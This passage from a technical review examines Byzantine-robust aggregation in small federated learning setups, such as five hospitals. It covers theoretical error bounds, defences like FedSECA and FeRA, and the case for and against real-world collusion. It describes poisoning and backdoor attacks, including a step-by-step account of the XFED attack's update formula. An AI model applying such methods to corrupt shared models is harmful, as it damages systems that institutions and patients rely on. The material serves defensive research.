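Chen and colleagues list the coefficients that earlier work has proved for the common rules. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

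| | 5 clients, 1 colluder | 5 clients, 2 colluders | 100 clients, 2 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.33 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 36 | 0.13 |
| Median | 7.1 | 36 | 4.2 |
| Krum (with the extra neighbour) | 8 | 18 | 6.1 |

These guarantees hold for any number of clients, but they are far too pessimistic for five hospitals. The median of five values always lies between the smallest and largest values of any three of them. The smallest of three values can be at most √2 standard deviations below their mean, which happens when the other two are equal. The squared error is therefore at most twice the variance, so the median's true coefficient is 2 rather than 36, and 2 is the lowest possible. For a trimmed mean that removes one value at each end, a similar calculation with one colluder gives 1/3, also the lowest possible.

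By this measure, a federation of five has little to gain from a more sophisticated aggregation rule, because the trimmed mean is already as accurate as any rule can be against the number of colluders it is designed to tolerate. Even so, the error can still reach 1.41 standard deviations in every parameter.

*Fixing by Mixing* mainly proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying a robust rule. In the example, this works perfectly when D and E send −0.65, because A, B and C each become +0.10, and so does the median. But if D and E send +0.061, they are slightly closer to A than B is. A's update then becomes the average of A, D and E, and the median falls to +0.067. Without mixing, the median would have been +0.08.

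In theory, mixing brings the error of any standard rule to within a constant factor of the floor, which helps in a large federation where the median's coefficient is hundreds of times too high. But the constant matters when there are few clients. Wang and colleagues report that mixing provably helps if the attacker share is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the coefficient of the original rule. This threshold is always less than one ninth, so a federation of nine or fewer clients can't meet the condition with even one colluder.

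Errors in a single round carry over to the finished model. Suppose that the variance of the honest clients' gradients never exceeds $G^2$. (A client's gradient shows how its loss changes with each parameter, and a small step of honest training goes in the opposite direction.) *Fixing by Mixing* proves that with a suitable step size, after $T$ rounds, the squared length of the average honest gradient is at most

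$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{c}{T}$$

for at least one model along the way, which the server can identify. The constant $c$ depends on the starting model and the shape of the loss. At a model that suits the honest hospitals as a group, the average gradient would be zero. Longer training shrinks $c/T$ but not $4\kappa G^2$. If the hospitals have identical data, $G$ is zero and the colluders can only delay the result.

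### Misjudging the number of colluders

Robust rules other than the median usually need an estimate of $f$, which the server cannot observe. Chen and colleagues worked out what happens when the estimate $\hat f$ is wrong. If it is too high, the floor becomes

$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

An aggregation rule designed to tolerate $\hat f$ colluders must ignore any $\hat f$ clients who disagree with all the others, even if some of those clients are honest. For example, a rule designed to tolerate one colluder among seven hospitals must ignore any hospital that disagrees with the other six, even if that hospital is honest.

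| Prepared for | Lowest possible κ | Worst error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 colluder | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 2 colluders | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 3 colluders | 1 | 1 |

Preparing for three colluders when there is only one makes the floor five times as high. Even with no colluders, a five-member federation that prepares for two gets a floor of 2/3. This happens because the median limits the influence of an unusual honest member just as it would limit a colluder's. If the children's hospital from the earlier example sends −0.05 while the others send +0.08, +0.09, +0.10 and +0.11, the mean is +0.066, but the median is +0.09.

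Preparing for too few colluders is worse than preparing for too many. If D and E each send −0.65 and the server removes only one value at each end, one of the false values survives, and the average of the remaining three is −0.157. If they each send −65, the average is about −21.6. Chen and colleagues prove that underestimating the number of colluders can leave a rule with no guarantee and can make training diverge from any starting model. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the number of colluders, so it still tolerates two in five when the server expects one.

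They also tested the trade-off with a trimmed mean on the CIFAR-10 photographs, divided among 16 clients. The clients had very different mixtures of objects in one version and similar mixtures in another. Some runs included four attackers, who sent random numbers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

| Prepared for | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
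|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

The model was ruined when the server underestimated the number of attackers by one. Overestimating it reduced accuracy only slightly when the clients had similar data, but when their data differed and there were no attackers, preparing for seven lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. When the server prepared for four attackers and faced four, they lowered accuracy by only about two points if the clients had similar data, and if the data differed, the model did better with the attackers than without them. The attackers sent random numbers, a crude attack that trimming easily removes, so these results are better evidence of how much accuracy a cautious server loses than of what skilled colluders could do.

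Wang and colleagues suggest that a server unsure how many clients are colluding can assume the largest number its aggregation rule can handle, for example five of 11. This guards against divergence, but the experiment suggests it could considerably reduce accuracy when hospitals have very different patients.

### When honest institutions differ too much

So far, differences between hospitals have made the result less accurate without changing how many colluders the server can tolerate. That holds only if the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds a fixed limit $G^2$, whatever the current model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) points out that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line.

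Their counterexample has two honest clients and a model with one parameter, $\theta$. One client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is always 0. The mean gradient is $\theta/2$ and the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as the model moves away from zero. But the variance stays in proportion to the square of the mean gradient. They therefore use a condition called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, which has a term for such growth:

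$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert \nabla L_i-\nabla L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the group of honest clients, $\nabla L_i$ is the gradient of client $i$ and $\nabla L_{\mathcal H}$ is the honest average. $G$ accounts for the disagreement among honest clients' gradients that remains when the model fits the group as a whole, and $B$ accounts for the part that grows as the model moves away from that point. In the counterexample, $G$ is 0 and $B^2$ is 1.

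With this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} \;<\; \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The breakdown point is one half only when $B$ is zero. Five clients can withstand one colluder only if $B^2$ is below 3, and two only if $B^2$ is below 0.5.

An example with five hospitals explains the limit of 0.5. Suppose that a parameter matters only for a rare type of tumour, and that hospital A has no such patients, so its gradient for that parameter is always zero. The records of B and C support a value of 0, while the colluders, D and E, claim that theirs support some other value $z$. Three of the five hospitals are honest, but only two of those have evidence about this parameter, so the server can't tell which pair is lying. The colluders can make $z$ as large as they like, so the possible error is unlimited.

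Away from the best value, A's gradient is 0, and B and C have the same gradient, $g$. The mean of the three is $2g/3$ and their variance is $2g^2/9$, half the squared mean, so $B^2$ is 0.5. With one colluder among five, the worst case is three hospitals with no evidence, one honest hospital with some, and one colluder who contradicts it. The honest gradients are then 0, 0, 0 and $g$, and $B^2$ is 3.

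The next table gives the limit for other federations, together with the lowest possible $\kappa$.

| Clients | Colluders | Lowest possible κ | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 48 |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 0.5 |

Before rounding, the last two columns are reciprocals of each other, so the condition on the attacker share is the same as requiring $\kappa B^2 < 1$ for the best possible rule. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, explain this condition by treating a robust rule's output as an inexact version of the honest gradient. The squared error is at most $\kappa G^2$ plus $\kappa B^2$ times the squared gradient. If $\kappa B^2$ is below 1, then far from the solution the error is smaller than the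 gradient, and each step still leads downhill.

Even below the breakdown point, the guaranteed accuracy deteriorates. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that the honest clients' average loss can remain above its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward. For two colluders in five, the middle fraction is 2 when $B^2$ is zero and 10 when $B^2$ is 0.4. For one colluder, it rises only from 0.33 to 0.38 over the same range. A pair of colluders makes a small federation far more sensitive to differences between its honest members than a single one does.

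### How far the breakdown result reaches

The theorem assumes that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex, roughly meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but neural network losses do not have this shape. The error formula also requires $G$ to be above zero. The theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee for every problem that meets the conditions, so a particular group of hospitals may do much better. It does not cover algorithms with extra information, such as a set of trusted records on the server.

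$B$ is also hard to determine for a real federation, because its definition covers every possible model, including ones that training never reaches. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives a general estimate for convex losses, $B^2 = 2L/\mu - 1$, where $L$ is the strongest curvature in any client's loss. This is never below 1, so it could not certify a federation of five against two colluders. Gaucher and colleagues' version, $2(L/\mu-1)$, could do so only if the strongest curvature, $L$, were less than 1.25 times the weakest, $\mu$. That is unrealistic for most models, although the true $B$ may be much smaller than either estimate.

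Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, question fixing $G$ and $B$ in advance. They studied regression, in which a model predicts a number from measured features, and derived the differences between gradients from the data. In their analysis, the counterpart of $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of new records each client uses in a round. With enough records, the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ holds, and the server can again tolerate any number of colluders below half. Institutions with large databases seem likely to benefit.

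This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each client draws fresh records in every round, whereas a hospital normally trains on the same records repeatedly. The second is that the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance at every client, so every hospital's data are equally informative about every parameter. That excludes hospital A, which had no patients with the rare tumour, and such gaps are a major reason for hospitals to train together. Real differences in what the clients' data imply still cause an error of about $\kappa$ times the size of those differences, however many records there are.

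Other 2026 papers make the theory tighter. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved upper and lower limits on the remaining error that match, apart from constant factors:

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

With the lowest possible $\kappa$, this limit reduces to the 2023 formula without the curvature term. It is stricter for less accurate rules. For five hospitals with two colluders, the published formula for Krum gives a $\kappa$ of 18. A guarantee based on that value alone would require $B^2$ to be below 0.056 instead of 0.5. The proof uses a rule built to make the largest error that its $\kappa$ allows, so it shows that no better guarantee can be derived from $\kappa$ alone, but Krum itself may do better.

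The same paper separates lasting differences between clients' data from the random noise that comes from training on small batches of records. If each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, the error due to noise fades with training, but the error due to differences in data remains. In tests on handwritten digits with 17 clients, robust rules did worse than plain averaging when the clients' data were very different, even with large batches and no attackers.

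Gaucher and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient descent with a good robust rule comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Faster methods need fewer rounds of communication but tolerate a smaller share of attackers. In the worst case, the tolerable share shrinks in proportion to $\mu/L$ for ordinary descent and to $(\mu/L)^{1.5}$ for their accelerated method. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence without assuming any limit on the size of honest gradients, for an algorithm that also adds noise to protect the clients' records. None of these results raises the tolerable share of attackers above the limit of one half.

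### Worst cases and ordinary attacks

The bounds assume the most harmful updates possible, and real attacks often do much less damage. *Robust Distributed Learning* tests seven honest clients against three attackers, with each honest client holding a single, different data point. The trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing still trained a good regression model under four standard attacks, a result not explained by the older theory, which assumes a fixed limit on differences between clients.

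In tests by Wang and colleagues on handwritten digits, the final model's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. They sorted half of the training data by digit before distributing it among 20 clients, so that the clients' data differed. The table gives the final model's accuracy under two attacks. One sends random noise, and the other, inner product manipulation, sends the honest average, rescaled so that it is larger than the honest updates.

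| Attackers | Rule | Random noise | Inner product manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | Median | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| 5 of 20 | Trimmed mean | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| 7 of 20 | Median | 94.4% | 57.8% |
| 7 of 20 | Trimmed mean | 94.3% | 60.6% |

All four cases are within the limit of nine colluders for 20 clients. Random noise did almost no harm, but seven attackers using a better method reduced the median's accuracy by more than a third. Under a third attack, also with seven attackers, the version of Krum with the extra neighbour averaged 66% with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so it evidently worked in some runs and failed completely in others.

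## What do experiments show as the number of clients shrinks?

Two colluding hospitals can do more harm in a federation of five than in a federation of 100. This may be because the server has fewer honest updates to compare, because the two hospitals make up 40% of the clients instead of 2%, or both. Many experiments use 50 or more clients, and how well their results apply to a federation of five depends on the reason. A test with 40 colluders among 100 clients is a fair guide to two among five if the attackers' share explains most of the harm, but it may not be if the number of clients also matters.

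### The same share in federations of different sizes

Calculating how far colluders shift the median can separate the two explanations. Suppose honest updates for one parameter follow a bell curve and the colluders all send huge negative values. With two colluders among five hospitals, the median is the lowest of the three honest values, on average 0.85 standard deviations below the centre of the curve. With 40 among 100, it lies midway between the tenth and eleventh lowest of the 60 honest values, on average 0.96 standard deviations below the centre. The table gives the average shift for these and other cases, in standard deviations of the honest updates.

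| Clients | Two colluders | 20% of clients collude | 40% of clients collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

Two colluders have almost no effect on the median of 100 clients. When the share of clients that collude is held constant, the shift in the median hardly depends on the size of the federation, and is slightly smaller with five clients. The median is therefore more vulnerable in a small federation almost entirely because the same number of colluders makes up a larger share of the clients.

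The number of clients has more effect on how much the shift varies. With two colluders among five clients, the shift exceeds 1.5 standard deviations for nearly 20% of parameters, because the lowest of the three honest clients' values is sometimes very low. With 40 colluders among 100, this happens for less than 1% of parameters. The number of clients also matters for aggregation rules whose conditions depend on client counts and not only on the proportion colluding, such as Krum, which tolerates 40 colluders among 100 but not two among five.

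### Changing the number of clients in a round

Shejwalkar and colleagues varied how many clients the server selected for each round while keeping the share of compromised clients at 1%. Changing the number selected had no noticeable effect on most attacks, though the experiments used a cross-device setting.

The exception was model poisoning against plain averaging, which became more harmful as the server selected more clients. A single compromised client can send an update large enough to stop the model from learning, and a larger round is more likely to include one. If 1% of clients are compromised, the chance is 22% in a round of 25 clients and 39% in a round of 50.

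These results are only weak evidence that the share of clients compromised matters more than the number of clients. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks on norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean mostly reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is too little damage to show clearly whether the number of clients makes a difference.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's test of the min-max attack showed that client sampling can also weaken an attack. The model can recover in rounds with few colluders. When the same five hospitals take part in every round, the number of colluders doesn't vary, so the model doesn't get this chance to recover.

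### How little a tiny share achieves

Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured how much damage attackers could do when they controlled shares of clients that the researchers considered realistic for phones. The table gives the accuracy of models trained with plain averaging.

| Data | Clients in total | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
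|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST handwriting | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, and some are uncertain. The introduction gives the loss from model poisoning on the handwriting data as ten percentage points, but the results section gives it as about two. The CIFAR-10 figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of attackers, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

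With a robust rule, accuracy fell by one percentage point or less at these shares on all three data sets. The study used the highest accuracy the model reached during training, which can miss an attack that ruins the model later. The final models may therefore have been less accurate than reported.

### Two attackers among five, six or seven clients

Benjamin and colleagues tested federations much closer in size to the five hospitals. Their own aggregation rule, FedSECA, holds a vote on whether each parameter should go up or down and ignores the updates that disagree with the result. In each round, the server does the following:

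1. It compares every pair of updates. Two clients agree if their updates have the same sign for more parameters than they have opposite signs.
2. It gives each client a voting weight. This is the number of clients it agrees with, including itself, minus the number it disagrees with, divided by $n$. Negative weights become zero.
3. For each parameter, it adds up the weighted votes to choose a direction.
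4. It shortens long updates to the median length and limits each entry to the median size for that parameter. It then keeps only the largest 10% of each client's entries.
5. For each parameter, it averages the remaining entries that have the chosen sign.

The server can also blend the result with the previous round's update to smooth out noise.

If D and E reverse the direction of honest training while A, B and C agree with one another, each honest hospital agrees with three clients, counting itself, and disagrees with two. Its weight is (3 − 2)/5, or 0.2. D and E each agree with two clients and disagree with three, so their weight is zero. If A, B and C send +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12 for one parameter while D and E send −0.65, the vote is positive and the server ignores both false values. If the parameter is also among the largest 10% of entries for all three honest hospitals, the result is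 about +0.10, the mean of the honest values.

With only five clients, one honest hospital can gain too much power. If D and E make their updates agree with A's on slightly more than half of the parameters, A agrees with everyone and gets a weight of 1, while B, C, D and E get 0.2 each. A then outweighs the other four combined and decides every vote in which its entry is not zero. With 40 colluders among 100 clients, the attacker share is the same and an honest client in A's position would still have a weight of 1, but the other 59 honest clients would have a combined weight of 11.8. A's control of the vote is therefore an effect of the number of clients.

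Benjamin and colleagues compared FedSECA with plain averaging and ten defences on three image data sets, with two attackers in each case:

- They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs artificially among five clients, with different mixtures of objects.
- They divided EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use, among seven clients by geographical region.
- They divided FedISIC, a set of skin-lesion images, among six clients by hospital.

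The attackers knew every honest update and the server's rule. They tried seven attacks, including *A Little Is Enough*, min-max, reversed updates and magnified ones. The table gives each rule's F1 score with no attack, followed by its lowest F1 score under any of the seven. F1 takes account of both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, 2 of 5 | EuroSAT, 2 of 7 | FedISIC, 2 of 6 |
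|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.88, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.77, 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.89, 0.02 | 0.97, 0.02 | 0.72, 0.00 |
| Krum | 0.76, 0.02 | 0.54, 0.41 | 0.22, 0.06 |
| FLDetector | 0.88, 0.02 | 0.97, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.24 |
| FedSECA | 0.81, 0.72 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.51, 0.45 |

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and looks for a group of clients whose updates don't fit the predictions. With two attackers among five clients, every rule except FedSECA, including those left out of the table, fell to 0.02 under at least one attack.

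The comparison is somewhat unfair to two of the older rules. With five clients, the trimmed mean removed 20% of the values at each end, or one value. That setting is meant for one attacker, but there were two. The comparison did not include the median, which tolerates two colluders in five.

Krum's guarantee requires at least seven clients when two collude, so it applied only to the satellite images. There, Krum scored 0.54 under four of the seven attacks, the same as with no attack. It evidently resisted those four, but because it learns from only one client's update per round, its model was much worse than the one plain averaging produced with honest clients.

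The skin-lesion test is the closest to the hospital example, and its results are mixed. FedSECA withstood all seven attacks, but with no attack it scored 0.51, a third lower than plain averaging's 0.77. Plain averaging also scored higher under four of the attacks, but fell below 0.1 under the other three. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that FedSECA discards small changes that the model needs to distinguish similar lesions. Hospitals would have to decide whether protection against the worst attacks is worth a less accurate model when nobody is attacking.

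The three tests can't show whether five clients are harder to protect than seven, because they also differ in attacker share, data and model. The CIFAR-10 model started from scratch, while the other two started from networks already trained on a large, general image collection. This made a considerable difference under inner product manipulation, an attack that reverses the honest clients' average update. With plain averaging, the score fell to 0.02 on CIFAR-10, but only to 0.53 on the skin lesions and 0.90 on the satellite images. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the satellite result to the very small updates used to adapt a trained model, which make the model hard for an attacker to disrupt.

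### How a vote changes with the number of voters

Benjamin and colleagues also repeated the five-client test, removing one part of FedSECA at a time. When every client had an equal vote, the score under inner product manipulation fell from 0.82 to 0.02. The two colluders both vote against the direction of honest training, so they form a majority whenever at least one of the three honest clients votes with them.

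How often the colluders win a vote depends on how much the honest hospitals disagree. If each honest hospital independently votes against the usual honest direction on 10% of parameters, at least one of the three in the federation of five will do so on 27% of parameters, which is enough for the two colluders to win. In a federation of 100 with 40 colluders, the colluders need 11 of the 60 honest clients to vote with them, which happens on only 3% of parameters. If each honest client's rate is 30% instead, the colluders win 66% of votes in the federation of five and 99% in the federation of 100.

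With many voters, the outcome is close to what the averages predict, whether that favours the honest clients or the colluders. Chance affects the outcome much more when there are only three honest voters. A small federation is therefore at greater risk than a large one when its honest members mostly agree, and at less risk when they often disagree.

### More clients and more attackers

Benjamin and colleagues also tested FedSECA with between five and 200 clients, but without attackers. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly, so every client had a similar mixture of images.

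| Clients | Images per client | Plain averaging (score out of 100) | FedSECA (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 25 | 2,000 | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| 100 | 500 | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| 200 | 250 | 48.1 | 55.3 |

FedSECA lowered the score by about two points with five clients but raised it by about seven with 200. Benjamin and colleagues believe it helps larger federations by removing noisy updates. However, each client had fewer images as the number of clients grew, so the noise may come from smaller local data sets, and a federation of 200 large hospitals might not show the same improvement.

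Another test kept the number of clients at 64 and raised the number of attackers from 8 to 17, 31, 34 and 40. FedSECA remained stable with 31 attackers, or 48% of the clients, and failed once attackers were a majority, about where theory predicts. Together with the five-client result, this suggests that FedSECA can withstand 40% attackers in federations of very different sizes. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because the 64 clients had similar data and the five did not.

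FedSECA is better suited to small federations because it compares every pair of updates, which takes a long time when there are many clients. On an ordinary processor, one round of aggregation took about five seconds for four clients and more than two hours for 256.

### Three colluders among ten clients

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) studied backdoors, which the FedSECA tests did not cover. In one experiment, three of ten clients colluded to insert a backdoor over 50 rounds. The colluders had different data, but their models were more similar to one another than the honest clients' models were, because all three were learning the same response to the trigger.

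Their defence, FeRA, uses this similarity together with other signs of a backdoor. The server runs each client's model on 64 sample inputs and records the values the model calculates just before it chooses an answer. Obioma and colleagues found that these values varied less in backdoored models than in honest ones. Their explanation is that a backdoor must reliably produce the same answer, so the model treats different inputs with the trigger in much the same way.

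The server flags a client if its values vary unusually little and its model points in a different direction from the shared model but closely resembles another client's. A separate test flags clients whose values vary far more than the median, which can indicate a magnified update. The server then reduces the influence of the flagged updates instead of discarding them.

A server has fewer pairs of clients to compare when it looks for collusion in a smaller federation. Ten clients with three colluders form three colluding pairs and 21 honest pairs, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of how similar honest clients usually are. Five hospitals with two colluders form one colluding pair and only three honest pairs. If two of the honest hospitals treat similar patients, their similarity may be hard to distinguish from collusion. FeRA's other two conditions might protect them, but the ten-client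 experiment does not test this.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, asked whether attackers need to communicate at all. In their attack, each compromised client calculates its own false update without any contact with the others:

1. It trains the current model honestly on its own data.
2. It looks at how much each parameter of the shared model changed in each previous round. For every parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation.
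3. It calculates the length of this list of numbers, $\mu$. This is an estimate of how far an update can deviate and still look normal.
4. It moves its honestly trained model by the distance $\mu$ in a harmful direction and sends the result.

The version that usually did the most damage changes the honestly trained model $v$ to

$$v' = v - \mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The paper defines $v$ as all the model's parameters, so this step shrinks every parameter towards zero. The clients all start the round from the same model, so their false changes point in nearly the same direction even without contact. But the paper also calls $v$ an update. If $v$ is an update, each attacker reverses its own honest update instead, and the false changes are only as similar as the honest updates were.

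Suppose the parameter in the hospital example rose by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in the past five rounds and is now 0.50. The median change is 0.10 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so $\mu$ is 0.14. Honest training would take the parameter to 0.59 at D and 0.61 at E. D and E instead send 0.45 and 0.47, which are updates of −0.05 and −0.03. If A, B and C send their usual +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12, the mean update falls from +0.10 to +0.044 and the median falls to +0.08.

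These attackers still share a plan. Mouri and colleagues imagine malware that installs the same method on every client it infects, so the clients do not need to exchange anything.

In one of their tests, 10 of the 50 clients (20%) attacked a CIFAR-10 model. The next table compares the losses, in percentage points, from XFED and two coordinated attacks. Min-max attackers pool their honest updates, while PoisonedFL attackers agree on a direction for all of training.

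| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss from XFED | Loss from min-max | Loss from PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.5% | 76.5 | 22.1 | 62.4 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 20.5 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 16.0 | 50.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| FoolsGold | 85.2% | 53.6 | 11.5 | 10.6 |

XFED did more damage than min-max against all five rules, so attackers with a fifth of the clients did not need to pool their updates. PoisonedFL did more damage than XFED against the median and, in a test on clothing images with 40 clients, against plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean. Agreeing on a direction in advance therefore helped against some rules, even though the attackers exchanged no honest updates.

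FoolsGold's protection varied widely. With FoolsGold in place, XFED lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 4.7 on the clothing images. On handwritten digits, FoolsGold worked poorly when the share of attackers was low, better at higher shares, and poorly again at the highest.

Mouri and colleagues also varied the attacker share on the digits from 1% to 30%. XFED became more damaging as the share rose, and 5% was enough to defeat five of the defences, including FoolsGold. The older attacks needed about 20% to have the same effect, and one compromised hospital in a federation of five makes up 20% of the clients.

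XFED was also compared with other attacks in a cross-device system in which the server selected 500 of 50,000 clients per round. With 20% of clients compromised, it remained the strongest attack against almost every aggregation rule. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' cross-device tests, attacks on robust rules did almost no damage when 1% or less of the clients were compromised. The two studies used different attacks, but the much larger share of compromised clients in the XFED test probably explains much of the difference in results. The XFED result also means that having many clients does not protect a model if a fifth of them are malicious.

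Most of these tests gave the clients similar data. When Mouri and colleagues made the clients' shopping records less alike, the XFED attack reduced accuracy by less, mainly because the model was already less accurate without an attack. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean the finished model was more accurate.

### What tests with 50 to 100 clients leave out

Mouri and colleagues describe their tests with 40 to 100 clients as cross-silo. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of untargeted attacks also typically had 50 to 100 clients, with 20% to 50% of them compromised. They consider model poisoning impractical in real cross-silo federations. The clients in those earlier studies had only 50 to 1,000 records each on average, far fewer than the members of the Cancer AI Alliance have.

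Attackers in such studies make up a similar share of clients to one or two colluders among five hospitals. The calculation for the median suggests that the average damage could be similar too. But ten colluders among 50 clients can compare ten honest updates of their own to estimate what the other clients will send, while D and E have only two. Benjamin and colleagues used two attackers but let them see every honest update, so their tests don't show how well two hospitals could attack using only their own data.

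It may also matter which hospitals collude. Five hospitals can form ten pairs, and a large cancer centre working with a small clinic may have a different effect from two medium-sized hospitals. In the FedSECA tests, the attackers were always the clients ranked fourth and fifth. If researchers divide data randomly among 100 clients, one group of 40 colluders is much like another, so results from a single group are more likely to apply to others.

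Dividing a single dataset artificially among clients can also leave out important differences between institutions. A common method, which Benjamin and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, gives each client random proportions of each class. One client may get mostly frogs and another mostly lorries, but all the pictures come from the same collection. Real hospitals may also use different equipment and procedures, and a model has to cope with these differences even when the hospitals treat the same diseases. FedISIC preserves some of these differences because it keeps each hospital's images together.

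A direct test of the effect of the number of clients would keep the share of attackers, the amount of data per client and the differences between clients constant. It could, for example, compare two attackers among five clients with 20 among 50. Shejwalkar and colleagues kept the attacker share constant, but at only 1%. Benjamin and colleagues varied the number of clients in experiments without attackers, and varied the number of attackers only with 64 clients.

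These three groups tested images, shopping records and, in Mouri and colleagues' case, records of human movement. They did not test bank transactions or the fine-tuning of language models, in which clients adapt a model already trained on a large body of text. The results for pretrained image models suggest that fine-tuning can make some attacks less effective, but they differed so much between satellite images and skin lesions that it is hard to predict what would happen with text.

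## Would real institutions collude, or be compromised together?

In the experiments so far, researchers picked some of the clients and made them attack. In a real federation, hospitals D and E would need a reason to attack, or someone would have to take control of both. Researchers who dismiss the threat mostly mean that such an attack is unlikely, not that it would do little harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for instance, accept that under plain averaging one hugely magnified update is enough to ruin the model.

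### The sceptical case

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning requires false updates in round after round, so an intruder would have to change how a bank's or hospital's software behaves and keep control of it for a long time while professionals maintain it. They don't regard large data breaches as evidence that this is feasible, because those intruders steal information quickly and don't change the infrastructure.

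Institutions could also attack deliberately, but Shejwalkar and colleagues think this would take a strong incentive, such as money. Either several members would have to risk breaking their contract together, or one would have to hack into the others and risk criminal liability.

An intruder may also have more profitable options than poisoning the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with deep access to many phones could steal login credentials, commit bank fraud or demand a ransom. Likewise, locking hospital D's records and demanding payment looks more profitable than making a tumour detector slightly worse.

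Mouri and colleagues also call collusion unrealistic in cross-silo federations. They argue that breaching several clients would be extremely difficult because each is a trusted organisation with robust security and regular monitoring, and that coordination between clients would be easy to detect. They give no evidence for the claim about detection, which is doubtful when only two clients collude. D and E could agree on a list of signs before training, as in PoisonedFL, and exchange nothing during it.

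Huang and colleagues consider poisoning a lesser problem, citing experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which it had little effect on cross-silo learning. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. The experiments also covered only data poisoning.

### A test with poisoned patient records

The attackers in Shejwalkar and colleagues' cross-silo test were not institutions but some of the people whose data the institutions hold, such as patients or bank customers. The test worked as follows:

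1. The researchers divided these people equally among 50 institutions.
2. A small percentage of them were attackers. Each gave their institution false data, up to 100 times as much as an average person's. The false data consisted of real records with the wrong labels, plus altered copies to increase the quantity.
3. The institutions trained on everything they received without inspecting it, which favours the attackers.
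4. The attackers were either spread evenly across the institutions or concentrated in a few. With 50 attackers, for example, there could be one at each institution or all 50 at the same one.

Even with plain averaging, the attacks had a negligible effect on accuracy, whether the attackers were spread across institutions or concentrated in a few. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that honest people greatly outnumber the attackers at each institution in the first case, and honest institutions greatly outnumber the affected ones in the second.

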